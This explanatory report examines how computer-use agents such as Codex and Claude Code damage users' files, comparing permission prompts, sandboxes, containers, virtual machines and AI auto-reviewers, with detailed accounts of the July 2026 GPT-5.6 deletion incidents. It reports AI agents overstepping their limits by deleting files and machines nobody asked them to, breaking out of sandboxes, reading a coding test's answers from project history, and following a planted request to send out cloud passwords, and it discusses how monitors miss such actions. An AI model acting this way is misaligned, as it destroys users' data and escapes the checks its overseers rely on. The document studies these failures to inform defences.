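# Protection from the failures of computer-use agents, and how far it depends on the user's technical skill

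## How computer-use agents cause damage, and what isolation does about it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that acts on a computer for a person by running commands, editing files, or clicking and typing in programs and websites. Examples are Claude Code and Claude Cowork from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and the open-source OpenClaw. A chatbot's mistake produces wrong text, but an agent's mistake may delete everything in a folder. How much the person loses depends largely on isolation, a technical limit on what the agent can reach, enforced by something other than the AI model. Some products come with this limit already set up (vendor-supplied isolation). With others, the user has to install or configure it (user-built isolation), which takes skills many users do not have.

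### From a request to a deleted file

Suppose a person starts an agent in a folder of old work and types "clean up this folder". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent turns such a request into commands, and other agents work in much the same way. The agent program first assembles a long text, called the prompt, from general instructions, a list of available tools, the name of the current folder and the user's words, and sends it to the language model. The model returns either a closing message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something. Often this is a command for the shell, the text interface programmers use to operate a computer. The agent program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a closing message.

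For the folder, the first command would probably just list the files. A later one might look like this:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives this command as an example of what an office worker without technical training should not have to judge. It searches the current folder (the dot) and all its subfolders, and runs `rm` on each file whose name ends in ".tmp". `rm` deletes a file without moving it to the trash.

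The error can enter at several points. "Clean up" may mean sort, archive or delete, and a temporary file may be the only saved copy of something. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) uses almost the same request to argue that no list of forbidden operations can settle whether a deletion is safe, because the answer depends on how the user organises their work. The dot stands for whatever folder the agent is in, so the same line does far more damage one level up. A file the agent opened earlier may also have contained text that steered the model. Once the model has produced the line, three things between the tool call and the disk can still stop it: a question to the user, a rule in the agent program, or a refusal by the operating system.

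### Three sources of harm

The first source of damage is a careless or misunderstood instruction. The agent follows one reasonable reading of the words when the user meant another, so nothing has malfunctioned. Better models help only in part, because only the user has the missing information. Asking the user helps more; Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that could do so improved their success on tasks by up to 74 per cent.

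The second is a mistake or overreach, where the model takes a harmful action that no one asked for. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in July 2026. As examples of overreach, Anthropic reports that Claude models have broken out of a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers expect stronger models to make fewer plain errors but find more ways around restrictions.

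The third is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a file, message or web page as instructions. A document in the cluttered folder could contain a line telling the agent to upload all the other files there. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and current models cannot reliably separate the two. Training has made the attack harder, but an attacker who can plant text in many places gets many attempts. On one benchmark, Anthropic puts the success rate against its model Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1 per cent for a single attempt and 5 to 6 per cent after a hundred attempts that adapt to the model's responses.

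These sources can overlap. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in an internal exercise, tricked a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. One of its routine-looking steps was to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so the model had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in such a case, which here means keeping the password file out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

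Much of the recorded damage from AI agents involved no outside attacker, although most discussion of agent security concerns attackers. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data-security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using sources including incident databases, the security press and community threads. They sorted the records with prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases that mattered to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system did harm with no outside attacker. The most frequent outcome was deletion of data or code, with 65 cases, most of which involved coding agents that ran without a confirmation step.

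Cyera sells a product, Agent Guardian, that addresses the problem described in its study *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). The study's figures are also hard to reconcile. The outcome categories add up to 218, and the study describes the 188 cases once as having no attacker and once as having touched corporate production systems. It counts robotaxis that froze in traffic, which only loosely fit the idea of an agent on someone's computer. The study is good evidence that agents do serious damage without an attacker, and that deletion is a common form of it. It cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ended well. Cyera also selected for cases that mattered to companies, so the study probably undercounts private users' losses.

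### The powers an agent inherits

An agent on a person's own computer normally runs under that person's account. The operating system checks which account issued a command, not whether a human or a model wrote it, so the agent can do whatever the user can. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) calls this inherited access "ambient authority". It lets the agent do things unrelated to its task, such as opening tax returns or using logins stored in the browser. The agent may even be able to rewrite its own permission rules, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out, because these are often stored in ordinary files.

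They also measured how much of it goes unused. They recorded which files and system calls agents and humans used on desktop tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that covers browsers, office programs and similar applications. A system call is a program's request to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or send data over the network. The unprotected machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The tasks used roughly a quarter of those system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were exposed.

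An agent could in principle complete its task with most of its permissions removed, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones it needs. Huang and colleagues had a person use each application first, recorded what access the application needed, and gave the agent the same access. They acknowledge that these recordings are incomplete, because agents also run scripts that people do not, and that installing software or changing system settings needs separate rules. Even with the right permissions, the few files the agent needs may be the ones at risk, as in the request to clean up a folder.

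### Five barriers, from the weakest to the strongest

**The permission prompt** asks the user to allow or refuse a single action. This is a check on the agent but not isolation, because an approved command runs with all the user's powers. The prompt blocks whatever the user recognises as wrong. For the `find` line, the user has to know that `rm` deletes and which folder the dot means. Wang and colleagues judge that raw command text is usually enough for technical users to decide, but usually not for others. Even experts tire as the prompts accumulate, an effect called approval fatigue. Automatic rules that decide in the user's place must also work out what a command does. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists, among the hard cases for such rules, a "read-only" command that runs another program. `find` can be such a command, because its name suggests that it only searches, but its `-exec` option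 can run `rm` to delete files.

**The sandbox** doesn't require anyone to understand the command. The operating system restricts which files and network addresses a program may use. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox applies these restrictions to every shell command and any program the command starts. If the limit is the current folder, a `find` command that starts deleting one level up can't delete anything outside that folder, but it still deletes files inside it.

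The gaps in these sandboxes are easy to overlook. Bolin writes that Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool, so add-on tools from other suppliers have to provide their own protection. Claude Code's file-editing tools and add-ons also run outside its built-in sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. That guide rates the set-up effort as minimal on a Mac and low on Linux, where the user first installs two packages. On Windows the sandbox works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment, which the user must have running.

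Good sandboxing stops attacks. Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents against five attacks that a sandbox should prevent. Nanobot resisted all five, but the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which is off by default. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, fell to all five. The other two agents each let one attack through because of small mistakes.

**A container** encloses the whole agent, including add-ons, in a package with its own view of files and running programs. The user chooses which folders to pass in, and the agent can't see the rest of the disk. All containers on a machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let a program escape. The agent can also delete anything passed in with write permission. Anthropic rates the effort as medium, or medium to high for a container the user designs. The user needs to work with Docker, the usual container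 software, and check which folders the agent can change, which passwords it can find, and which network addresses it can contact.

A **virtual machine** is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the agent inside it can reach the real computer only through chosen openings. If the agent wrecks the virtual machine, the user's own system keeps working. In *Coding Agent VMs on NixOS with microvm.nix*, Stapelberg (2026), a programmer, uses one because he wanted to stop reviewing every command. His agent sees no personal files, and if malware gets in, he discards the machine and starts again. A developer in Atomic Object's *How I Used Lima for an AI Coding Agent Sandbox* likewise shares only source code with the agent. The agent can still damage files in a shared folder, so the virtual machine offers no protection when the user's request concerns that folder. A backup or a copy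 would protect those files. Anthropic calls the virtual machine the strongest separation and rates the effort as high.

**The vendor's remote machine** is a virtual machine in a data centre, where the agent has no path to the user's disk. It isolates the agent no better than a local virtual machine does, but the vendor builds and maintains it. Anthropic rates the effort for subscribers as "none", although working on code stored at GitHub also requires an account there. Huang and colleagues count two main drawbacks: the user's data has to be moved to the remote machine, and the agent loses the applications and open windows that make a personal computer useful to it.

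None of these isolation methods protects anything outside the machine. Halamish and Tokarev describe a case from April 2026 in which a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a login problem in a test environment and sent a destructive request to the company's live systems at an outside host. The request deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. A virtual machine on the developer's laptop would have prevented this only if it had also kept the login credentials from the agent or blocked the connection. The same is true of sent e-mails and payments, which even the rollback system of Huang and colleagues cannot undo.

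### What it takes to build a virtual machine

The word "high" in a table of set-up effort says little to someone who has never done it. OpenClaw documents a short route for putting its agent in a virtual machine on a recent Mac, under the label "experienced users":

1. Install Lume, a program that creates virtual machines.
2. Type `lume create openclaw --os macos --ipsw latest` to make the machine and put macOS on it.
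3. Go through the Setup Assistant in the new system and turn on Remote Login, which allows control over SSH, an encrypted text connection.
4. Type `lume run openclaw --no-display` to start the machine without a window.
5. Connect over SSH, install OpenClaw there and configure its message channels.

The second step involves more work than it seems to. A new virtual machine starts out empty. According to Apple's *Installing macOS on a Virtual Machine*, the user must then obtain an installation image, set up a configuration that suits it, create the machine and install the image. Cua's *Run OpenClaw in a local macOS VM* requires a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 60 gigabytes of free disk space. Its option to skip the Setup Assistant leaves the new machine with remote access on and "lume" as both username and password. An experienced user would change these login details at once, but a beginner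 would see no particular reason to.

Octopus Deploy, a software company, takes another route and uses Vagrant, a tool that creates virtual machines from a written specification. Mac users of Parallels must also install a Parallels component and Linux users one for libvirt, while Windows users need VirtualBox or Hyper-V. In its instructions, the company expressly does not promise safety against malicious prompts. A developer could perhaps do all this in an afternoon. A non-technical user, meaning someone who can't be expected to read commands or configure a sandbox or virtual machine, would be following the instructions without understanding them and couldn't tell whether the result isolates anything.

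Ready-made products make isolation less dependent on the user's technical skill. Docker (2026) promotes small, disposable virtual machines for coding agents on macOS and Windows, so users don't have to build their own. They still have to learn that the product exists, install it, and start the agent inside it.

### Default stances

Pirch and colleagues tested agents in their recommended default settings wherever they could, because they reasoned that a typical user would run them that way. Choosing stricter settings took expert knowledge, and the researchers argue that security should not depend on it. If they are right about typical users, the default settings matter more than the full range of available barriers. Wang and colleagues distinguish four main default stances in their survey of agent products as of April 2026.

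| Stance | What the agent may do before the user changes anything | Examples from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Everything; the user must add limits | Aider, a coding agent without a sandbox |
| Partial | Common actions freely, risky ones after approval | Claude Code, Cursor |
| Closed | Only what the configuration allows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Tiered | Different things in different layers of the product | OpenClaw |

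The labels are rough. Codex's "closed" default, a mode named workspace-write, cuts off the network but lets the agent change files in the project folder. An agent in that mode could run the `find` line in that folder without asking, but the line would fail anywhere else. Claude Code would, by default, ask the user first. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode, another such agent, allows everything inside the project, asks mainly when a command reaches outside it, and has no operating-system isolation. The "tiered" label doesn't guarantee isolation either, since OpenClaw has that label but no sandbox.

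Wang and colleagues trace every public incident in their collection to the open stance. This supports strict defaults less than it seems to, because two of their examples of openness, the "YOLO" mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI and Cursor's Auto-Run, skip approvals only after someone turns them on. Such settings matter as much as defaults. The most dangerous is full-access mode, in which the agent runs without a sandbox and can do anything the user can do on the machine. A safe default must therefore limit the damage an agent can do and require a deliberate act to switch off. The second requirement is hard to maintain in practice. Wang and colleagues found that most products let users widen an agent's permissions during a session but not narrow them, so each click on "always allow" stays in force. They also found that users of closed systems often relax the settings and later forget they did.

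## OpenAI Codex: the file deletions of July 2026

Codex comes with a sandbox, and its commands run there unless the user changes the settings. Codex nevertheless deleted several people's files or databases in July 2026. The reports began right after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July, and they concerned the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later found that such deletions mostly happened in full-access mode, which users have to switch on themselves.

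### What the users lost

Matt Shumer, an investor who runs an AI start-up, lost most of his home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, desktop and settings. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* dates the loss to 10 July. Shumer was using Codex in its "ultra" mode. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), the model works harder in this mode and delegates parts of the job to other models. During a cleanup task, one of these sub-agents ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. The `-r` extends the deletion to every subfolder, and the `-f` stops the command from asking for confirmation. Shumer stopped the command after it had deleted most of the files.

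Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, lost a live database three days later through a different mistake. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* records that Lemos had asked for sample data to test with on his own computer. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup command, `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`, which empties the users table and all tables that depend on it. This would have been routine in a test database, but the project's stored address for the test database led to the live one.

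A third developer, Joey Kudish, lost files but restored them from backups. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Codex finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested. A sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory.

Similar losses had occurred four months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.4. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that files had vanished from the desktop and several project folders on 7 March. A student in the same thread had asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder, a request much like "clean up this folder" above, and Codex deleted about 700 gigabytes from the laptop's main drive. Both users had used full-access mode, and the student accepted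 part of the blame.

### The home-directory error

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, published an explanation on 16 July, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports". The deletions happened most often when full-access mode was on and Codex ran without the sandbox and without automatic review, a check by a second AI agent. The model would try to change a setting called `$HOME` to define a temporary folder, and then delete the real home directory by mistake.

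The error is easier to follow in steps:

1. An operating system keeps short named values, called environment variables, for programs to look up. On a Mac, `HOME` contains the location of the user's home directory, for example `/Users/maria`. When `$HOME` appears in a command, the shell replaces it with that location.
2. The model wants a place for temporary files, so it tries to change `HOME` to something like `/tmp/job`.
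3. After the work, it tidies up with `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which should delete only the temporary folder.
4. If the change is not in force when this command runs, the shell fills in the original value. The command then becomes `rm -rf /Users/maria`.

Sottiaux did not explain in the statement why the change failed to apply. One ordinary cause would be that a value set in one shell session does not carry over to the next. The command looks the same whether it is harmless or disastrous. A permission prompt showing `rm -rf "$HOME"` would alarm most programmers, but even they could not tell from that line alone which folder it would delete. Someone who does not know what `$HOME` means would have no basis for judging whether to approve it.

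The default sandbox limits the damage here. If Maria's project were inside her home directory, Codex could still delete the project's files, but her photographs and tax returns would survive.

### The default configuration

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults as of June 2026. Codex could read files, and it could edit files and run commands without asking in the workspace, which consisted of the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`. It had to ask before editing anything elsewhere or using the network. The workspace's `.git` folder was read-only. Programmers use Git to store earlier versions of their files, so anything saved there should be recoverable even if the agent deletes the working copies.

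Codex also checked at the start whether a folder had such a version history and, if not, recommended read-only mode, in which every edit and command needs approval. This helps non-technical users in particular, because their folders of letters and invoices rarely have a version history. However, users can decline the recommendation, and the approval request still shows them a command they may not understand.

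How much the user had to do depended on the operating system, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains.

| System | What enforces the sandbox | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt, which is part of the system | Nothing |
| Linux | bubblewrap, a separate program, with a filter on system calls | Install bubblewrap |
| Windows | Codex's own Windows sandbox | Nothing further when running in PowerShell |
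| Windows with WSL2 | The Linux sandbox | Set up WSL2 and install bubblewrap in it |

On Linux, Codex came with a substitute for bubblewrap, but some Linux versions block a function that the substitute needs. Codex then displayed a warning, and OpenAI's instructions offered a command that lifts the block. A user who copied the command would switch off one of Linux's restrictions to make the sandbox work, probably without knowing what the restriction was for.

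### Why people left the sandbox

Users could turn off the sandbox with very little effort. In the Codex app, a menu below the text box offered "Default permissions", "Full access" and a custom configuration. In the command-line version, users could type `/permissions` during a session or start Codex with the option `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short. The long name is a clear warning, but "Full access" sounds more like a convenience, even though it removes both the sandbox and the approval requests.

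OpenAI researchers had described in April why people used this mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the default interrupted people for ordinary network requests and small scripts, which often made it impossible to leave the agent working in the background. Frustrated users switched to full access. Others kept the sandbox but wrote exceptions so broad that it gave little protection. Within OpenAI, a sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, and a Python program can delete files as easily as `rm` can. Some people also approved commands they did not understand, because they were tired or lacked expertise.

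Full access is a sensible choice in some set-ups. For example, Codex's sandbox may fail to start inside a Docker container, and OpenAI then advises using full access and relying on the container for isolation. The case for full access is much weaker when the agent runs directly on a computer that holds the only copy of someone's files, because it saves interruptions but removes the sandbox without replacing it with another barrier.

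Windows users had a further reason to switch. According to Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox*, Codex had no sandbox on Windows before its launch there in March 2026, and the first version damaged other software. It gave its special sandbox accounts permission to read everything under `C:\Users\`, which stopped some users' SSH keys from working. One user traced faults in the Vivaldi browser and a craft-design program to the same permission changes. Reinstalling the programs did not help, and the faults went away only after someone removed the new permissions by hand. OpenAI suggested editing a configuration file to switch to another sandbox mode, which is little help to a beginner. Gadget Hacks relies on other outlets, and its chronology is inconsistent because it dates the complaint to February, before the launch.

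A redesign in May 2026 limited writing to the workspace and blocked the network by default, but Codex could still read widely across the machine. The sandbox could also interfere with ordinary work. A Windows user in the forum thread on data loss had turned on full access because the sandboxed agent could not create files without running Python scripts, and about 240 gigabytes later disappeared from the user's second drive.

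OpenAI seems to have been stricter with its own staff. In May 2026 it published an example of the kind of configuration it uses internally, which permits only read-only mode and the default workspace-write mode (OpenAI, 2026). Employees cannot override such requirements. Private customers, who have no administrator, could choose full access from a menu.

### Automatic review

OpenAI introduced automatic review in April 2026 to remove the interruptions while keeping the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how it works. The main agent stays in the sandbox. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, such as editing a file in another folder, Codex sends the request to a second AI agent instead of to the user. This reviewer receives a shortened record of the conversation and the exact action requested, then approves or refuses the action. After a refusal, the main agent has to find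 a safer method or ask the user. Three refusals in a row end its turn.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no permission. The reviewer checked the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask. A person would have faced 3 interruptions instead of 720. These figures measure convenience and don't show whether the 713 approvals were correct. They also come from professional developers, and Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios vary with the work and the settings.

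The same team tested safety separately, on artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of dangerous actions caused by overeagerness, the kind of fault OpenAI had found in GPT-5.6. It refused 99.3 per cent of actions caused by prompt injection. That figure fell to 90.2 per cent when the test also covered destructive deletions and data tampering, though the researchers considered most of the missed cases too minor to refuse. They say explicitly that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

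In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, an article on a blog about Codex, Vaughan describes a case in which the reviewer failed. In April 2026 an agent rewriting a program from Python to Go decided that the new version was complete enough and asked to delete the old project. The reviewer approved the `rm -rf` command, and the user lost everything in the project. Vaughan blames Sol, but Sol was not yet available, so an earlier model must have been responsible. The case still shows a limit of the reviewer, which can recognise a dangerous command more easily than it can tell whether the user still needs the old files.

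Automatic review was also off by default, so permission requests went to the user. In full-access mode the agent never asked for permission, so automatic review had nothing to check. The conditions in Sottiaux's explanation (full access, no sandbox, no automatic review) therefore mostly resulted from a single menu choice.

### The warning before release

OpenAI knew before the general release that Sol was more prone to such actions than its predecessor. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the models on 9 July, compares Sol with GPT-5.5. The researchers cut off records of OpenAI staff's coding sessions partway through and had each model continue them. The tools were simulated, so neither model could break anything real. An automatic monitor graded the continuations from 0 to 4.

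Severity level 3 means misaligned behaviour that would probably surprise a reasonable user and meet with strong objections. For instance, the model might disable a monitoring system, upload sensitive data to an unapproved service, or erase cloud data without asking first. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI had not seen from Sol. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI called the absolute rates low. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

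Vaughan puts the rates at 0.003 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.019 per cent for Sol, a sixfold increase. These rates do not support Vaughan's conclusion that a heavy user, whose agent performs thousands of actions a day, would almost certainly suffer a destructive one within a working week. OpenAI graded whole turns, which can each contain many actions, so 0.019 per cent would mean about one turn in 5,300. Level 3 also covers much besides deletion. OpenAI cautions that results from its own staff's sessions are a poor measure of how safe the model is for outside users.

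One example in the system card closely resembles the July deletions. A user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them, so it chose numbers 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost.

OpenAI had also changed how it guarded against accidental deletion. With earlier models, it had added cautious instructions to the prompt. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting users' data even when the prompt lacked those instructions, partly so that the models could work more independently. In a test with files the agent was supposed to leave alone, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding damage and matched it on a combined measure that also counted finishing the task.

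The system card advised users to supervise the model's coding work, especially on long tasks. This advice works only for users who can follow what the agent is doing. Axios reported that on the same day OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for documents, spreadsheets and presentations that runs on the same models, and offered it to users of all tiers in its Mac and Windows apps. None of the July losses described here involved that product, but many of its users could not supervise an agent as the system card recommends.

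### Did any deletion happen behind the sandbox?

Vaughan writes, citing a Digital Applied blog post, that none of the reported deletions happened while Codex's sandbox or approval requests were active. OpenAI, which had investigated some of the cases, made a weaker claim. Sottiaux said that the deletions "most commonly" occurred in full-access mode, which Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reported as "almost always".

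The individual reports are also too incomplete to support a claim about all cases, though none proves that the sandbox failed. Shumer acknowledged using full access. it-daily's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Accidentally Deletes User Files* links the deletion of databases to the same mode, but Ticong's account does not give the mode for Lemos or Kudish. Another user in the forum thread lost dozens of project folders while running Codex in the code editor VS Code, and did not mention the mode when describing the loss.

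Even if every reported deletion happened in full-access mode, a few cases would be weak evidence that the sandbox prevents deletions without figures for how many people used each mode. If nine in ten long sessions ran with full access and the sandbox made no difference, five reported deletions would all fall in full-access mode 59 per cent of the time by chance. If only half the sessions used full access, the chance would be about 3 per cent. OpenAI could work out the real share from its own records, but nobody can do so from posts on X.

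Self-reports are also a biased sample, because the sandbox probably makes deletions both less harmful and less likely to be reported. Shumer's post drew millions of views because he had lost nearly everything on his Mac. A developer whose sandboxed agent deletes one project folder has little reason to tell anyone after restoring it from Git.

The better argument for the sandbox is how it works. With the default settings, the operating system would have blocked Codex from deleting Shumer's files outside the workspace. In Lemos's case, Codex would have needed his approval to contact a database on the internet. He might well have given it, since he had no reason to suspect that the test address was wrong.

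### Repairs and later incidents

According to Techzine, Sottiaux stressed that the model should not behave like this even when a user has deliberately removed the protections. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare. The company promised more safeguards, steps to guide users towards safer permission settings, and a detailed post-mortem within days.

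A new version of Codex, released on 16 July, expanded its detector to recognise more forms of the forced `rm` command. Vaughan says this detector blocks destructive commands whatever the permission settings, and counts it among four layers that would each have prevented the reported incidents. That can hardly be true of the version Shumer used, since his agent ran an ordinary `rm -rf` on his home directory and nothing stopped it. Vaughan acknowledges that a list of forbidden patterns cannot anticipate every way of writing a deletion.

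Further changes followed in August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* summarises Sottiaux's account of three repairs. OpenAI instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletion commands, and added safety training to discourage destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported the fix on 20 August. The instruction about `$HOME` partly reverses OpenAI's earlier decision to rely on training instead of cautious prompts. It should help prevent the error Sottiaux described, but it would not have helped Lemos, whose agent never confused two folders. The Daily News summary does not say how many users were affected or break them down by permission mode, and both figures are needed to test the claim about the sandbox.

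Other August releases changed the permission settings. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* that the 5 August version made permission changes more visible, so that someone who switches on full access by accident is more likely to notice. It also tightened the automatic review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities. Two days later, OpenAI added the option `--approve-for-me`, which turns on automatic review without the user having to edit configuration files (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). The same release removed `--full-auto`, a sandboxed setting whose name was easy to confuse with full access. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a November version improved the safeguards that depend on whether the user trusts a project, along with Codex's behaviour on Windows and macOS.

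On the evening of 12 August, between the new releases and the report of the fix, a user of the Codex app for Windows lost files from the top level of the C: drive, from Program Files and from other folders outside the project. The visible task that day was mainly to find out why a plug-in for the drawing program CorelDRAW was not working. Windows still started, but many of its functions and installed programs no longer worked. The user could not find the command responsible and asked OpenAI to check whether it had needed approval and whether the sandbox had worked as intended.

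## Claude Code: permission prompts that require reading commands

Anthropic at first relied on the user to limit what Claude Code could damage, whereas OpenAI relied mainly on a sandbox for Codex. Claude Code originally could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic explains that this could work only because the typical user is a developer, who can read shell commands, knows what `rm -rf` does and already installs code from untrusted sources several times a week. Such a person can probably judge what the agent is about to do and how risky it is.

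On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode by default, in which a second AI model decides on most actions instead of the user. Anthropic also published unusually detailed figures on how people respond to permission prompts. Because it used them to justify the change, it matters what each figure measures.

### Commands that look alike

These two commands differ only at the end:

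`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/`

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first command deletes three folders inside a project, which is ordinary cleanup. The second also deletes the user's home directory, because `~` stands for that directory. According to Docker, which sells isolation for agents, Claude Code ran the second command during a routine maintenance job. The developer lost documents, family photos and years of projects. The command also deleted the Mac's stored passwords, so Claude Code could no longer connect to Anthropic's servers. A developer who reads the whole line should catch the mistake, but to a non-technical user `~/` looks no more dangerous than `plan/`.

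Some commands are hard even for developers. Anthropic gives this example in its documentation on permission modes:

`find . -name '*.tmp' -exec sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*" _ {} \;`

The command looks much like the harmless `find` command in the first section. It is meant to empty every folder whose name ends in ".tmp", with `$1` standing for the folder's name. But the double quotes let the shell fill in `$1` too early, when it normally has no value, so the command becomes an instruction to delete everything from the top of the disk. With single quotes around the inner script, it would empty only the ".tmp" folders.

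The names of settings can also mislead. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode also lets the agent delete files in the working folder with `rm` without asking, although the name suggests that it only covers changes to text. Someone who chose this mode and typed "clean up this folder" could lose files without seeing a prompt.

### What the approval rate measures

Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of Claude Code's release. Its usage data showed that people approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had risen to 97 per cent, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

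An approval rate can't prove that users are inattentive, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and five of the requests are dangerous. A perfectly attentive user approves the other 995, and a user who never reads anything approves all 1,000. Both rates are higher than the ones Anthropic found. Measuring attention requires knowing how often people approve the dangerous requests.

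Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), and 110 got past both the testers and auto mode.

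The testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than people at their own computers. This can't explain the whole gap, because even people three times as careful would have approved most of the commands.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. More importantly, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, before they had much chance to tire, so fewer prompts would solve only part of the problem.

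Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for a whole job, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for permission to take a single action. They may read plans more carefully, or a plan may contain more to disagree with. A plan is easier for a non-technical user to follow, but it doesn't show the commands that will carry it out.

Research on phone permissions found similar problems long before coding agents existed. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Android then listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. In both groups, only 17 per cent paid attention to the list. Only 3 per cent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android later began to ask for sensitive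 permissions when an app needs them, but the results are still a warning for agents, because shell commands, unlike Android's permission descriptions, are not written for ordinary people.

### Permissions that widen

Many users reduce the number of prompts themselves. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to intervene when something looks wrong instead of checking each step. This can be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but Anthropic acknowledges that noticing when the work goes off course takes technical skill and attention. Interrupting also offers little protection against a deletion that finishes within seconds.

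By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules that in practice allow almost anything, such as one for every command that starts with `python`. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, Claude Code's nearest equivalent to Codex's full access.

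Wang and colleagues had described this tendency in April, in their paper on agent security as a problem of interaction between agents and people. They examined 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins. Fifteen of the products let users approve individual actions, but a single programming task can trigger dozens of prompts and turn users into what they call "OK-button machines". Users are then tempted to click "always allow", and the permissions this widens tend to stay wide. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during development work. The researchers attribute this serious case to overly broad permissions, because the agent's configuration let it write to live systems.

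Auto mode undoes a little of this widening. When a session enters the mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest rules, including those for `python`, until the user leaves it. The second model checks the commands instead.

### The sandbox and the pasted request

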